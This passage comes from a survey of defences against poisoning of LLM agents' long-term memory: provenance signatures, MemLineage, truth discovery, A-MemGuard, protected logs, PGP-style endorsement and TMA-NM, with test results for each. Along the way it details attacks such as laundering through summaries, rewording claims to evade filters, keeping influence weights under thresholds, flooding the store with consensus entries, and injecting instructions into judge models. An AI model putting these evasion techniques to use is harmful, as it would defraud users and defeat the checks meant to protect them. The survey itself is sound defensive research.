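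The argument depends on the initial labels being right. If the firm trusts a supplier's portal and someone breaks into it, the false number enters memory as trusted. Outsiders can also abuse the rule, because any text they get in front of the agent can lower the trust of what it writes next. So the argument is strong for payments, where a wrong action does much more harm than a delay, and weaker for ordinary notes.

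### What a signature proves

Another way to protect memory is for each writer to sign its entries with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who wrote an entry and whether it has changed since. This stops a stranger from inserting a memory under Ana's name. But if the agent summarises a stranger's page and signs the summary, the signature is valid and shows only that the agent wrote the summary, not where the account number in it came from.

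Tamper-evident storage has the same limit. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that such storage can reveal that an entry has changed but not that its content is harmful.

The minimum rule still needs signatures, because an intruder who could edit the store could otherwise change "untrusted" to "trusted". A signature does not ensure that a link was correct when it was recorded. In their provenance survey, Wang and colleagues treat protecting a record as separate from producing it, and they found few systems that reported tamper-evident records.

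### MemLineage

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) combines signatures with a derivation graph. Each entry contains its text, writer, time, trust label and parents, with a weight for each parent. It also contains hashes (short fingerprints) of the source data and of the text in the model's context when the model wrote the entry. The writer signs the whole entry.

The system then adds the entry to a Merkle log, a tree of hashes whose top value depends on every entry. Changing an old entry changes the top value, so an auditor who kept the earlier value can detect the change. A deletion adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place.

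There are four labels: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived and trusted, 2 for derived and untrusted, and 3 for external. Higher numbers are less safe, so taking the lowest trust means taking the highest number. Each parent's weight, between 0 and 1, estimates how far it influenced the new entry. The system ignores parents whose weight is not above a threshold, τ, and gives the entry the highest label among the rest:

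label(c) = max of label(p) over parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Suppose τ is 0.3, Ana's instruction has label 0, and M1 has label 3 because it came from a web page. If M1's weight is 0.8, M2 gets label 3. If the weight is 0.2, the system ignores M1 and M2 gets label 0, the same as something Ana wrote herself. An entry also gets label 0 if none of its parents has a weight above τ. Raising τ therefore makes the system less cautious.

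When the agent retrieves an entry, MemLineage checks its signature and its place in the log. It drops the entry if either check fails and otherwise attaches the label. A gate then examines any sensitive action, such as making a payment, sending an email or running code. Rules for each tool specify which kinds of source may supply each parameter. For instance, a trusted bill may supply the recipient of a payment, but an outside to-do note may not. The gate can allow the action, refuse it, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace the untrusted value with one from an authorised source.

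All this takes little time. Writing an entry took about 0.21 milliseconds and verifying one took about 0.08, while a call to a large language model typically takes hundreds of milliseconds. Those figures exclude estimating influence with a second language model, which adds a call for every entry written.

### Estimating influence through a language model

Denning recognized that data can influence a result without being copied into it. Her example is a program with the line "if a = 0 then b := 0". If b starts out nonzero, anyone who sees b afterwards knows whether a was zero, even though the program never copied a into b. She called this an implicit flow.

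Suppose an agent reads a web page that falsely says another company has taken over a supplier. The agent looks up that company in the register and stores its account number. The number is an exact copy from a good source, but the page determined which number the agent copied.

One can find such flows in an ordinary program by reading the code, but a language model has no comparable code to read. One safe answer is to assume that everything in the model's context influenced everything it wrote. According to *SPA* (2026), a system called Fides combines the labels of all the information its planning model has seen and checks each tool call against the combined label. MemLineage has three methods for estimating influence.

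The coarse method gives a weight of 1 to every item the agent retrieved before writing. It catches implicit flows from those items, but it also passes on distrust from items that didn't affect what the model wrote. With any τ below 1, it amounts to the minimum rule.

The second method uses another language model, the judge, to score how far each candidate parent influenced the text. This can keep an entry from inheriting the low trust of a page that didn't influence it. However, the judge also has to read the page, which could contain an attacker's instruction to give it a low score. Ouyang and Hou present the candidates to the judge as quoted data, tell it not to follow instructions in them, and limit it to 20 candidates of 2,000 bytes each. They acknowledge that these measures reduce the risk but don't remove it.

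The third method adds up the model's attention weights, the internal values that determine how strongly it draws on each part of its context. This requires access to those weights, which companies that sell models as an online service generally do not provide. Ouyang and Hou describe this method as the strongest of the three but leave measuring it to later work.

The threshold becomes harder to set as chains lengthen. Distrust reaches the end of a chain only if the weight of every link is above τ. Ouyang and Hou assumed a judge that starts out confident and becomes less so at each step, with the weight of link K given by

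w = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1)

| Links in the chain | Weight of the last link | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | caught | caught | caught |
| 2 | 0.630 | caught | caught | caught |
| 3 | 0.441 | caught | caught | missed |
| 5 | 0.216 | caught | missed | missed |

The last link is always the weakest, so the threshold must be below 0.9 for a chain of one link, 0.441 for three and 0.216 for five. A firm that tested only single summaries could choose 0.50 and find that it worked every time, but after three rounds of rewriting the same setting would turn a stranger's claim into a trusted memory. Distrust disappears entirely at the first link that fails, rather than fading along the chain.

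This schedule is an assumption that nobody measured on a real judge. Each weight is based on comparing an entry only with its immediate parent, so it is not obvious why the fifth comparison should be harder than the first. Long chains are still likely to cause trouble, because a judge that detects each link 95% of the time, with independent errors, will detect all five links only about 77% of the time. Lowering the threshold catches more links but also marks more harmless entries as untrusted.

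Ouyang and Hou prove that distrust persists along any chain whose links are all above the threshold. This guarantee is weaker than that of the two-line proof because it depends on the estimates. Hu and colleagues compare rival systems with their own and judge that MemLineage only partly meets the requirement that trust cannot rise through derivation.

### Tests of MemLineage

The main tests ran three attacks against an agent with no defence, with signatures alone and with the full system. In the first, an outsider without a registered key plants a memory that a particular phrase triggers. In the second, the attacker gets a harmful memory stored through a legitimate route, so it carries the agent's valid signature. The third is laundering, in which the agent summarises an untrusted source, stores the summary under its own name and later acts on it.

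| Defence | Planted memory | Harmful memory with valid signature | Laundered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Signatures only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MemLineage | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These attack success rates come from a deterministic test harness, a program that runs the same scripted attack in the same way each time. No language model is involved, and 1,000 repeat runs gave identical results. A rate of 1.00 means that the scripted action went through. It doesn't estimate how often a real agent would fall for the attack. A harness like this can test whether the software works as designed and which component makes the difference. Here it shows that inherited labels can stop laundering, while signatures do not.

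It cannot show how often a real judge misses a link or what an attacker would try next. The main tests used the coarse method, so they support the minimum rule but provide no evidence that estimating influence works.

Ouyang and Hou also scripted three ways to bypass their own system, and all three succeeded at the default settings. In the first, the agent wrote a memory without recording its untrusted parent. In the second, an attacker kept the untrusted parent's weight at 0.20, below a threshold of 0.30, while trusted documents scored highly. In the third, the claim passed through five summaries, as in the schedule above. Stricter settings stopped all three in the harness. One of these settings blocks sensitive actions based on memories with no recorded parents, but it also blocks a genuine reminder that the user stored directly.

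Tests with real models support the same conclusion, but they were small. An agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. With no defence, gpt-5.3-codex carried out the forbidden action in 5 of 20 trials, and gpt-5.4-mini did so in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model ever did, but because there were so few trials, the 95% intervals for the true rate still extend to 16% for the first model and 28% for the second. A third model, gpt-5.2, never attempted the action even without a defence.

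The researchers then tried six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks hidden in tool results. Without a defence, one of the six attacks succeeded. When the researchers set up the agent to trust instructions in tool results, all six succeeded, both with no defence and with signatures alone. Every version of MemLineage stopped all six. Refusing the bad payments let the agent finish two of its six original tasks, while replacing the bad values with authorised ones let it finish four. However, the correct bill details and their trusted labels came from the benchmark, and a firm would have to get them from its bank or its own list of suppliers.

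An agent can easily block attacks by giving up its memory. A comparison version that withheld all memories stopped the three scripted attacks but failed all four harmless tasks, while MemLineage completed all four. In 13 further cases, trusted and untrusted material appeared together before a sensitive action. Refusing whenever any untrusted text was present allowed none of the intended actions. Checking each parameter separately allowed nine of them and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. How much the rule hinders everyday use is a larger question, discussed later.

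### What M2 may be used for

The minimum rule leaves M2 at 0.3, or at "untrusted" if the system uses labels. The agent may still recall M2 and tell Ana that it found the number on a web page, but it may not use M2 to justify a payment. The number may well be correct, but the restriction applies whether or not it is, because anyone might have altered the page.

Ana's standing instruction does not change this. Checking each parameter shows that she authorised the monthly payment but that the recipient came only from the web page. Hu and colleagues go further. Under their rule, a permission given in advance, such as one to pay the rent every month, applies only if no untrusted content entered the context in which the agent proposed the payment. Otherwise, the owner must approve that exact payment.

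Adding the register as a parent would not raise M2's trust, but the agent could write a new item, M3, from only Ana's instruction and the register. M3 would get the register's trust of 0.9, which is above MAP-Graph's threshold for a high-risk action. The agent would have to write M3 without M1 in its context, or the coarse method would count M1 as a parent again. In Hu and colleagues' design, M3 would still stay at the lowest level, because the model wrote it and because tool results start at that level. Ana would still have to approve the account.

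## Third view: a claim should earn trust by being checked

The minimum rule keeps M2 at 0.3 even if the account number in it is correct. Supporters of checking object that the firm needs to know whether the number is right, and the page's reputation is only indirect evidence of that. A careful bookkeeper can swap two digits, and a poor source is often right, since most people who publish an account number want to be paid. If a page's score of 0.3 is accurate and it makes 100 claims, about 30 of them are true. Inheritance gives all 100 the same trust, while checking can separate the true claims from the false ones.

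### Truth discovery

Often there is no official register to check a claim against, only several sources that partly disagree. Truth discovery methods handle this case by rating a source as more accurate when its claims are probably true, and a claim as more probable when accurate sources make it. Because each rating depends on the other, the methods start with a guess about the sources' accuracy, then re-estimate the claims and the sources in turn until the ratings stop changing much.

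Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, set out a simple version. It assumes that each fact has one true value and n false ones, and that sources err independently. A source with accuracy A gives the true value with probability A and each false value with probability (1 − A)/n. By Bayes' rule, its vote then has the weight

w = nA / (1 − A)

The program scores a value by multiplying the weights of all the sources that give it. A value that no source gives has a score of 1. The program then divides each value's score by the total for all n + 1 values to get its probability. A source's new accuracy is the average probability of the values it gave.

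Suppose three websites, P, Q and R, describe a company. P and Q give its founding year as 1998, and R gives 1989. P lists the head office in Leeds, R lists it in Bradford, and Q doesn't list a head office. Let n be 10 and every site's starting accuracy be 0.8, so each vote has a weight of 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40. The score for 1998 is 40 × 40 = 1,600, the score for 1989 is 40, and the nine other possible years score 1 each. The probability of 1998 is 1,600 / 1,649, or 0.970. Leeds and Bradford each have a probability of 40 / 89, or 0.449.

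| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded in 1998 | – | 0.970 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Head office in Leeds | – | 0.449 | 0.669 | 0.842 |
| Head office in Bradford | – | 0.449 | 0.085 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of P | 0.800 | 0.710 | 0.834 | 0.921 |
| Accuracy of Q | 0.800 | 0.970 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy of R | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.043 | 0.004 |

The tie breaks in round 2 without any new evidence about the head office. P agreed with Q about the year, so P's accuracy is now higher than R's and its vote for Leeds counts for more.

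With more rounds, the program moves closer to certainty about Leeds, which is far too confident when the only evidence is that two sites agreed about a year. If Q copied the year from P, their agreement is not evidence at all, and R may have lost credibility for being right. The estimates are more stable when each source makes many claims, or when the program starts from facts someone has already confirmed.

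### Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong's team at Google applied truth discovery to the web. Sixteen programs called extractors turned the text of web pages into triples, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Extractors introduce far more errors than the pages contain, and the simple method would attribute those errors to the pages.

In the team's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as USA, two give it as Kenya, and two don't mention it. Five extractors of mixed quality produce twelve results for USA and twelve for Kenya. If each pairing of a page and an extractor is treated as a separate source, the two answers look equally likely.

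The team's model therefore has two layers. The first estimates whether a page contains a statement, based on how often each extractor misses or invents statements. The second estimates whether the statement is true, counting each page once. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6, the model gives USA a probability of 0.995 and Kenya 0.004.

Agent memory needs the same distinction, where the language model is the extractor. If the agent miscopies a digit, M1 is wrong but the web page isn't, so lowering the page's score would be a mistake.

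The data contained 2.8 billion triples from more than 2 billion pages. The model scored only pages and websites with at least five triples that it rated as correctly extracted. About 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites met this threshold, so most pages were not scored.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were accurate. They took 1.3 billion triples with known answers, grouped them by predicted probability, and compared each prediction with the share of triples in the group that were true. The average squared gap was 0.061 for the simple method and 0.042 for the two-layer model. When they set the starting accuracies using Freebase, a large database of facts, the gap fell to about 0.004 for both. This may overstate the gain, because Freebase also supplied most of the answers for the test. Still, confirmed facts seem to have helped more than the better model did.

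Knowledge-Based Trust scores had almost no relation to PageRank across 2,000 randomly chosen sites. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust. The researchers examined 100 random sites that scored above 0.9 for Knowledge-Based Trust and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Links mostly measure popularity, so a small supplier's site can be accurate and still rank low.

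Twelve of the 100 sites had too many trivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for example, could earn a high score by stating that each film is in Hindi. An attacker could exploit this by publishing hundreds of trivial facts and one false account number, much as the EigenTrust spies earned trust with good files.

### WikiTrust

*A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) describes a system that treats each edit as a check on earlier ones. When someone revises an article, the system measures how much of each earlier contribution remains. The contribution's author gains reputation according to its size, how much of it survived, and the reputation of the person who kept it. An author whose work others quickly undo loses reputation. To damage a rival's reputation, a user must delete the rival's text, not just leave a bad rating, and risks their own reputation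 if someone restores it.

The researchers ran the system on the entire Italian and French Wikipedias, about 5.6 million revisions, to test whether an author's reputation at the time of an edit predicted how long the edit would last. In the French edition, excluding anonymous users, 5.7% of edits were short-lived, meaning that the next few revisions undid 80% of the change. Among authors with low reputations, 23.9% of edits were short-lived. Reputation therefore helped predict which edits would last, but about three-quarters of the edits by low-reputation authors were not short-lived, and authors with better reputations made about two-thirds of the short-lived edits.

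Newcomers start with the same low reputation as known vandals because, if the system trusted newcomers more, vandals would register new accounts.

WikiTrust, the software that grew out of this work, coloured doubtful text orange. It gave a passage a higher trust rating if reputable authors had revised the article and left the passage unchanged. *A Wikipedia Literature Review* (2011) describes this kind of trust as how far the crowd has trusted the text and will trust it, which is different from whether the text is true. WikiTrust appeared to be inactive by 2012, and its server was offline by 2017.

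Survival in an agent's memory would be weaker evidence for a claim than survival on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors had the chance to see a passage and remove it, but a false account number can stay in a memory store for months because nobody has looked at it.

### Judging a memory by its content

Some defences for agent memory scan text for warning signs. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint to give each memory a risk score. The score rises with phrases meant to steer later behaviour, such as "from now on", and with the sudden appearance of an unfamiliar contact or supplier. Payment details get extra weight whatever their source, and a memory that contradicts an existing one is held until the user confirms it. This scheme would rightly flag M1, but it would also flag the correct account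 number of any new supplier.

An attacker can also avoid the warning signs. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied false memories that a required safety step, such as validating a source, has already taken place. An agent that believes such a memory skips the step. They tested these attacks against their version of SENTINEL, a filter introduced in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) that looks for suspicious wording. The filter stopped every attack that used the original wording. Once they reworded the claims in ordinary language, nearly every attack on GPT-4o succeeded with or without the filter.

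The filter also blocked about a third of legitimate skips, because a genuine log entry and a forged one can use the same words. Laundered summaries cause a similar problem because, as Ouyang and Hou point out, they are authentic summaries of what the model read, so nothing in the text distinguishes them from harmless ones. Some researchers claim to have proved that defences based on content alone are unsound, a claim that bears on the fourth view.

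Comparing memories with one another gives a system more evidence for judging them. In *A-MemGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a memory can look harmless by itself and do damage only in certain situations. Their example is a note to prioritise urgent-looking emails, which seems reasonable until a fraudulent email arrives. Their system retrieves several memories for each task, normally four, and the language model reasons from each one separately. The system discards any memory whose reasoning differs too much from the others. It also stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson, and the agent revises any later plan that resembles it.

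On tasks with health records, every attack succeeded without a defence. With A-MemGuard, success measured at the retrieval stage fell to about 2% or less, but between 6% and 36% of attacks still succeeded from end to end, depending on the model and search method. Accuracy on harmless tasks ranged from about one point higher to twelve points lower. In one of these set-ups, comparing more memories cut the attack success rate from 42% when the system retrieved two memories to 4% when it retrieved eight.

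*MAFIA* (2026) reports a less favourable outside test, which ran A-MemGuard's official code on another set of medical-record tasks, with four memories retrieved each time. The code flagged 72 to 81% of the planted records that were retrieved, but also 41 to 48% of the harmless ones, so an agent that discarded every flagged record would lose much of the benefit of its memory.

Wei and colleagues assume that most memories are genuine. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, their defence fails when an attacker floods the store with false entries that agree with one another, because those entries become the consensus. The defence also needs other records for comparison, and the adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, skips validation when there is only one record.

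The supplier case could run into either problem. M1 may be the only memory that contains the account number. Or the agent may have written three notes from the false page and one from the register, so the correct number would be outnumbered three to one.

### Checking a memory against something outside it

A programming agent can often check a remembered fact against the code. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes memories that contain a subject, a fact, a reason for keeping it, and citations to particular lines of code. In one example, the fact is that a version number must match in three files, and the citations point to the relevant line in each.

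Before using a memory, the agent opens the cited lines. If they contradict the memory or no longer exist, the agent's instructions encourage it to store a corrected version. If they support the memory and it is useful, the agent stores it again with a new date. Memories expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's public preview announcement (2026).

GitHub tested this by planting false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories, but it gives no counts. In live trials, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it didn't. That comparison shows the value of the memory system as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

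The method suits code because the memory describes the code itself. Even there, finding three matching version numbers doesn't prove that they must match. For most other sources, opening the citation shows only whether the memory matches the source. If M1 cites the web page, the agent will find the same false account number there, and M1 will pass. This check is still useful, since about half of the citations in Liu and Zhao's audit didn't support their memories, but it can't replace the register.

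Rahman and Kim's own defence checks memory against a record the attacker cannot write to. Whenever a safety step runs, the trusted software that carries out the agent's actions adds an entry to a protected log. If the agent later proposes to skip the step because its memory lists the step as completed, the system looks for a log entry for the same step and subject. If there is none, the step runs. The table shows their results for GPT-4o.

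| Defence | Reworded attacks that succeeded | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Wording filter (SENTINEL) | 99% | 67% |
| Detector of unusual entries | 85% | 100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 100% |
| Always repeating the step | 0% | 0% |
| Checking the log | 0% | 100% |

The detector in the third row is a simple stand-in for defences like A-MemGuard, so its result is weak evidence of how A-MemGuard itself would perform. Signatures failed because the attacker in these tests controlled a component with permission to write to memory.

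Checking a log of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds, roughly a thousandth of the time that one call to the language model takes. But the log protects only the decisions that developers connect to it. Rahman and Kim also note that an old entry stays valid indefinitely unless someone adds an expiry rule. The agent could validate a source in January and skip the check in June, even though the source had changed in between.

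A system can also keep the result of a check for later use. In *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, an agent stores each memory with a verifier's judgement of the task attempt it came from. Each memory has a measure of success, the verifier's confidence and links to conflicting memories, and the system uses these to rank, merge or retire it. The agent outperformed one using another memory system, ReasoningBank, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain was 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on one set of web tasks and 2.4 to 3.5 on terminal and software tasks. Verifying memories only once, without keeping the results, helped less.

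### What the register can and cannot settle

Truth discovery can quantify the effect of looking up the account number in the register. If the page's 0.3 and the register's 0.9 are accuracies and n is again 10, the page's vote has a weight of about 4.3 and the register's has a weight of 90.

If both give the same number, its score is about 386 out of 396, a probability of 0.97. If they differ, the probability of the page's number drops to 0.04 and the register's is 0.87. There are actually far more than ten possible wrong account numbers, so two independent sources would hardly ever make the same mistake by accident. But an attacker who had changed both entries would produce the same agreement.

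The agent also has to look up the right company, starting from the supplier Ana named and not from anything on the page. If it accepted the false report of a takeover, it would check the account number against the wrong company's entry in the register, and the number would match.

This check still relies on inherited trust, because the account number is now only as credible as the register. GitHub's agents similarly rely on the code, and Google's best results relied on Freebase. The second view gives much the same result when the agent writes M3 from the register alone. The views differ over M2. Under the minimum rule, the web page still lowers M2's trust, while under the third view the page no longer matters once a better source has confirmed the number.

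Some items, such as Ana's preference for paying on Fridays, cannot be confirmed in any register. The agent can search its log to see whether she said so, but that only checks where the item came from. The register cannot settle permissions either, because an entry in the register does not authorize a payment. A probability of 0.97 is above MAP-Graph's threshold for high-risk actions, but it is only the probability that the number is right.

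Checks also take time, some much more than others. GitHub found no significant delay from opening a few lines of code, while A-MemGuard has the language model reason separately about every memory it retrieves. Confirming a negotiated price might mean phoning the supplier. A firm would reasonably look up every new account number before paying, but it would not phone a supplier each time the agent recalled a delivery date.

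## Fourth view: trust rises only when someone entitled endorses it

The fourth view addresses permission, which checking cannot settle. It starts from the minimum rule, so M2 inherits the web page's low trust. Someone entitled to raise that trust can then do so through a recorded act called an endorsement. This compromise lets the firm use what it learns from outsiders, but no formula or summary can raise an item's trust by itself.

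This view depends on who may endorse something and what the endorsement covers. Users of the encryption program PGP have dealt with both questions since the 1990s.

### Who may vouch for a key

Each PGP user has a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to that user and check the user's signatures. Anyone can create a key with Ana's name on it, so people who have checked that a key is hers can sign it to vouch for it.

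The handbook for GnuPG, a free program of the same kind, separates two judgements. Validity is confidence that a key belongs to the person named on it. Trust is confidence that this person checks other people's keys properly before signing them, which makes it a form of referral trust. Users set the trust in each key's owner by hand, at one of four levels: unknown, none, marginal or full. The program then calculates validity. By default, it accepts a key for Ana if both of these conditions hold:

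1. Ana signed the key herself, or one fully trusted person with a valid key signed it, or three marginally trusted people with valid keys did.
2. The chain of signatures back to Ana's own key has at most five steps.

Suppose Ana has signed the keys of her bookkeeper, her accountant and her lawyer. All three have signed the supplier's key, and the supplier has signed a courier's key.

| Ana's trust in the signers | Supplier's key | Courier's key |
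|---|---|---|
| Marginal in the bookkeeper and accountant, unknown in the lawyer, full in the supplier | not valid | not valid |
| Marginal in all three advisers, unknown in the supplier | valid | not valid |
| Full in the bookkeeper, unknown in everyone else | valid | not valid |
| Marginal in all three advisers, full in the supplier | valid | valid |

Two marginal signatures are one too few to make the supplier's key valid. Ana's full trust in the supplier then does nothing for the courier's key. GnuPG ignores signatures from a key that is not fully valid, because an impostor could have made them. Even if the supplier's key is valid, the courier's key fails unless Ana has also recorded enough trust in how carefully the supplier checks keys.

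GnuPG never infers the right to vouch from anything else. EigenTrust does infer it, and the spies exploited that. If GnuPG did the same, an impostor who got one careless signature on a key could create a hundred more keys and validate them all.

The record of whom a user trusts also stays on that user's computer. Under IETF's *RFC 9580*, the 2024 standard for such programs, software should not send this record to other people and should ignore any such record from outside. A key therefore cannot carry a claim that its owner deserves trust.

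Setting trust by hand becomes difficult in large organisations where people come and go, as the Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust: Delegated Trust and Keyservers* points out. Later versions of PGP therefore added trust signatures, which let a signer pass on the right to vouch, up to a stated depth. Walfield (2022), in *OpenPGP Web of Trust*, describes how a program called Sequoia handles them. A depth of 0 is an ordinary signature. A depth of 1 lets the key's owner vouch for other keys, and a depth of 2 also lets the owner appoint others who may vouch. Along a chain,

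allowed depth = min(depth in the signature, previous allowed depth − 1)

In Walfield's example, everyone in a chain from Alice to Ed writes a depth of 2.

| Signature | Depth written | Depth Alice allows |
|---|---|---|
| Alice signs Bob's key | 2 | 2 |
| Bob signs Carol's key | 2 | 1 |
| Carol signs Dave's key | 2 | 0 |
| Dave signs Ed's key | 2 | signature not accepted |

Alice accepts that Dave's key is genuine, but Dave has no right to vouch for Ed. Bob and Carol tried to pass on more than Alice allowed, so the program reduced what they passed on.

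Sequoia's rules differ from GnuPG's in some respects. A path gets the lowest trust amount of any of its links, which is the minimum rule again. A user can also limit what another person may vouch for, such as email addresses at one company. A firm could similarly trust the register only for account numbers.

### How attackers can exploit an endorsement

Strict information-flow rules never let secret data become public or untrusted data become trusted. Hardly any useful program can obey them fully. Even a login page has to reveal whether a password was right. Programs therefore need exceptions. Declassification makes data less secret, and endorsement makes data more trusted than the data it was derived from. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines conditions that stop attackers from exploiting these exceptions.

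Robust declassification means that an attacker cannot influence whether a program releases information or what it releases. Suppose Ana's records are private, except that her agent may tell the supplier when the next payment is due. Text on a web page must not be able to make the agent send Ana's customer list instead.

Transparent endorsement means that a program endorses data only if the data's author could have read it. People can sometimes write data they can't read, as in a badly designed sealed-bid auction. Alice sends her secret bid to an auctioneer, who passes the sealed value to Bob. He cannot read it, but the program lets him calculate "Alice's bid plus one" and submit the sealed result. If the auctioneer endorses this as Bob's own bid, Bob wins every time by the smallest possible margin. Transparent endorsement forbids that endorsement because Bob could not have read the number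 he submitted.

Non-malleable information flow requires both conditions. Cecchetti and colleagues illustrate why with a password checker, which endorses a stranger's guess, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the answer. If the program lets the guess be secret data, faulty or malicious code can submit the stored password as the guess and let in a stranger who doesn't know it. Robust declassification alone permits this, because the program endorsed the guess first. If the guess must also be something the stranger could read, only someone who knows the password can get in.

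The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one. Cecchetti and colleagues built a small programming language that checks these conditions before a program runs, and proved that every program that passes satisfies them. According to *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), earlier definitions either forbade endorsement altogether or could not generally prevent malleable flows once they allowed it.

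Ana's approval can be genuine and still unsafe. If she approves "a payment to the account in your notes", she endorses whatever account number the notes contain when the agent pays, so an attacker who can change the notes can choose which account gets the money.

### TMA-NM

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) applies these ideas to agents. Its system, TMA-NM ("Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable"), targets three forms of laundering: an agent summarising an untrusted page in its own words, a trusted tool repeating text that an attacker supplied, and an attacker planting several items that seem to confirm one another.

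A monitor, which is trusted software outside the language model, labels each item when the agent stores it. The label depends on the channel the item arrived on and never on its wording.

| Channel | Origin label | What the item may do |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own messages | user | support actions |
| An authenticated tool on an approved list | trusted tool | support actions |
| The agent's own notes | agent | inform answers |
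| Web pages, documents and other outside material | untrusted external | justify no action |

The agent may still show untrusted material to the user, along with its origin. Anything derived from untrusted material also gets the "untrusted external" label, so M1 and M2 would both have it, even though the agent wrote them.

The monitor usually cannot inspect a tool's inner workings, so it treats the tool's output as untrusted if any input is untrusted. This rule would catch the false takeover report described earlier. The company's name came from the web page, so the register's answer would also be untrusted.

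When the agent proposes a consequential action, the monitor follows these steps:

1. It reads the value that matters for security, such as the account number in a payment.
2. It looks for untrusted memories behind that value. If there are none, it allows the action.
3. If there are some, it counts the independent trusted parties that confirm the value. If there are at least two, it raises the trust of those memories and allows the action.
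4. If there are fewer than two, it looks for an unused approval from the user for this exact action. If it finds one, it uses up the approval and allows the action.
5. Otherwise, it refuses.

The user's approval names the tool, the value and the amount, and includes a timestamp and a random number that prevents reuse. If anything changes the account number after Ana approves the payment, the approval no longer applies. The monitor also records its decisions in a tamper-evident log, which helps with audits but doesn't block anything.

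Confirmation counts only if it comes from trusted channels, so a web page gains no trust by labeling itself "bank-confirmed". The two parties must also be independent, which is often hard to establish. For example, they must not take their data from the same place.

Louck describes TMA-NM as an instance of non-malleable information flow, but uses "transparent endorsement" to mean that only a party trusted on the matter may raise an item's trust. The 2017 definition by Cecchetti and colleagues instead depends on whether the data's author could have read the data. Their proofs therefore do not automatically apply to TMA-NM.

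### The three theorems

Louck tested the design with a model checker, a program that explores every state a simplified system can reach. The simplified system had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. The security condition was that no untrusted item may cause a consequential action without confirmation from two trusted parties or a fresh approval.

The first theorem is that a defence breaks this condition if it relies only on an item's content or on a derivation link that rewriting can change. The checker found a three-step attack: write an untrusted item, paraphrase it, and act on it. The second theorem is that the system also fails if the monitor does not fix each item's origin when it is stored. The third is that fixing the origin and raising trust only by the permitted routes is enough to meet the condition. With both in place, the condition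 held in all 3,270 reachable states.

To extend the third result to larger systems, Louck used an inductive invariant, a condition that remains true after every step if it was true before. The checker confirmed this for the small model. Louck then gives a written argument that the number of memories and sessions should not matter, but no program has checked that argument.

The first theorem is less damaging to derivation graphs than it may sound. In the model, paraphrasing can break the link between a note and its source, and a defence that relies on that link then fails. But TMA-NM also needs a record that the agent used the web page when it wrote M2, or M2 could not inherit the page's distrust. Trusted software therefore has to record what went into each note, in a form that later rewriting cannot change. A system that applied the minimum rule to such a record would meet this requirement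 too. Louck accepts much of this, and counts a lineage system that carries origin labels in this way as a version of TMA-NM.

The theorem is stronger against defences that judge only content, because harmful and harmless notes can have the same wording. Louck also tested this by having a language model score each memory for malice and varying the threshold for blocking an action. Any threshold that blocked every attack also blocked every legitimate action. The strictest threshold that allowed all legitimate actions let through 25.9% of the laundering attacks.

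All three theorems assume that the origin labels are correct, so they offer no protection if an attacker takes over a channel that the monitor trusts.

### Tests on eight models

Louck's benchmark covers 12 fields, from payroll to healthcare, and five kinds of action, including payments, changes to settings and sending data. The eight models came from six companies and included GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table, "unconfirmed actions" are legitimate actions that rest on an untrusted source and that no trusted party has confirmed. A lower figure is safer, because the user should be asked before these actions are taken.

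| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed actions carried out without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content score | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

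TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts at each form of attack, so the 95% interval for each attack's true success rate extends up to 2%. It decided in about 1.3 microseconds, whereas a language model took about two seconds to judge the content.

In a separate study, attackers used blatant instructions, disguised ones, or forged confirmations written by someone who knew how TMA-NM worked. None of the 4,032 runs with TMA-NM ended in a forbidden action, compared with 31.2% of runs without a defence. The agents completed 95.9% of their tasks either way. When TMA-NM ran without its origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the route for raising trust, attacks still failed, but task completion fell from 96% to 77%. That drop is the best evidence for this view over a plain minimum rule, because the lost tasks needed outside information that trusted parties had confirmed.

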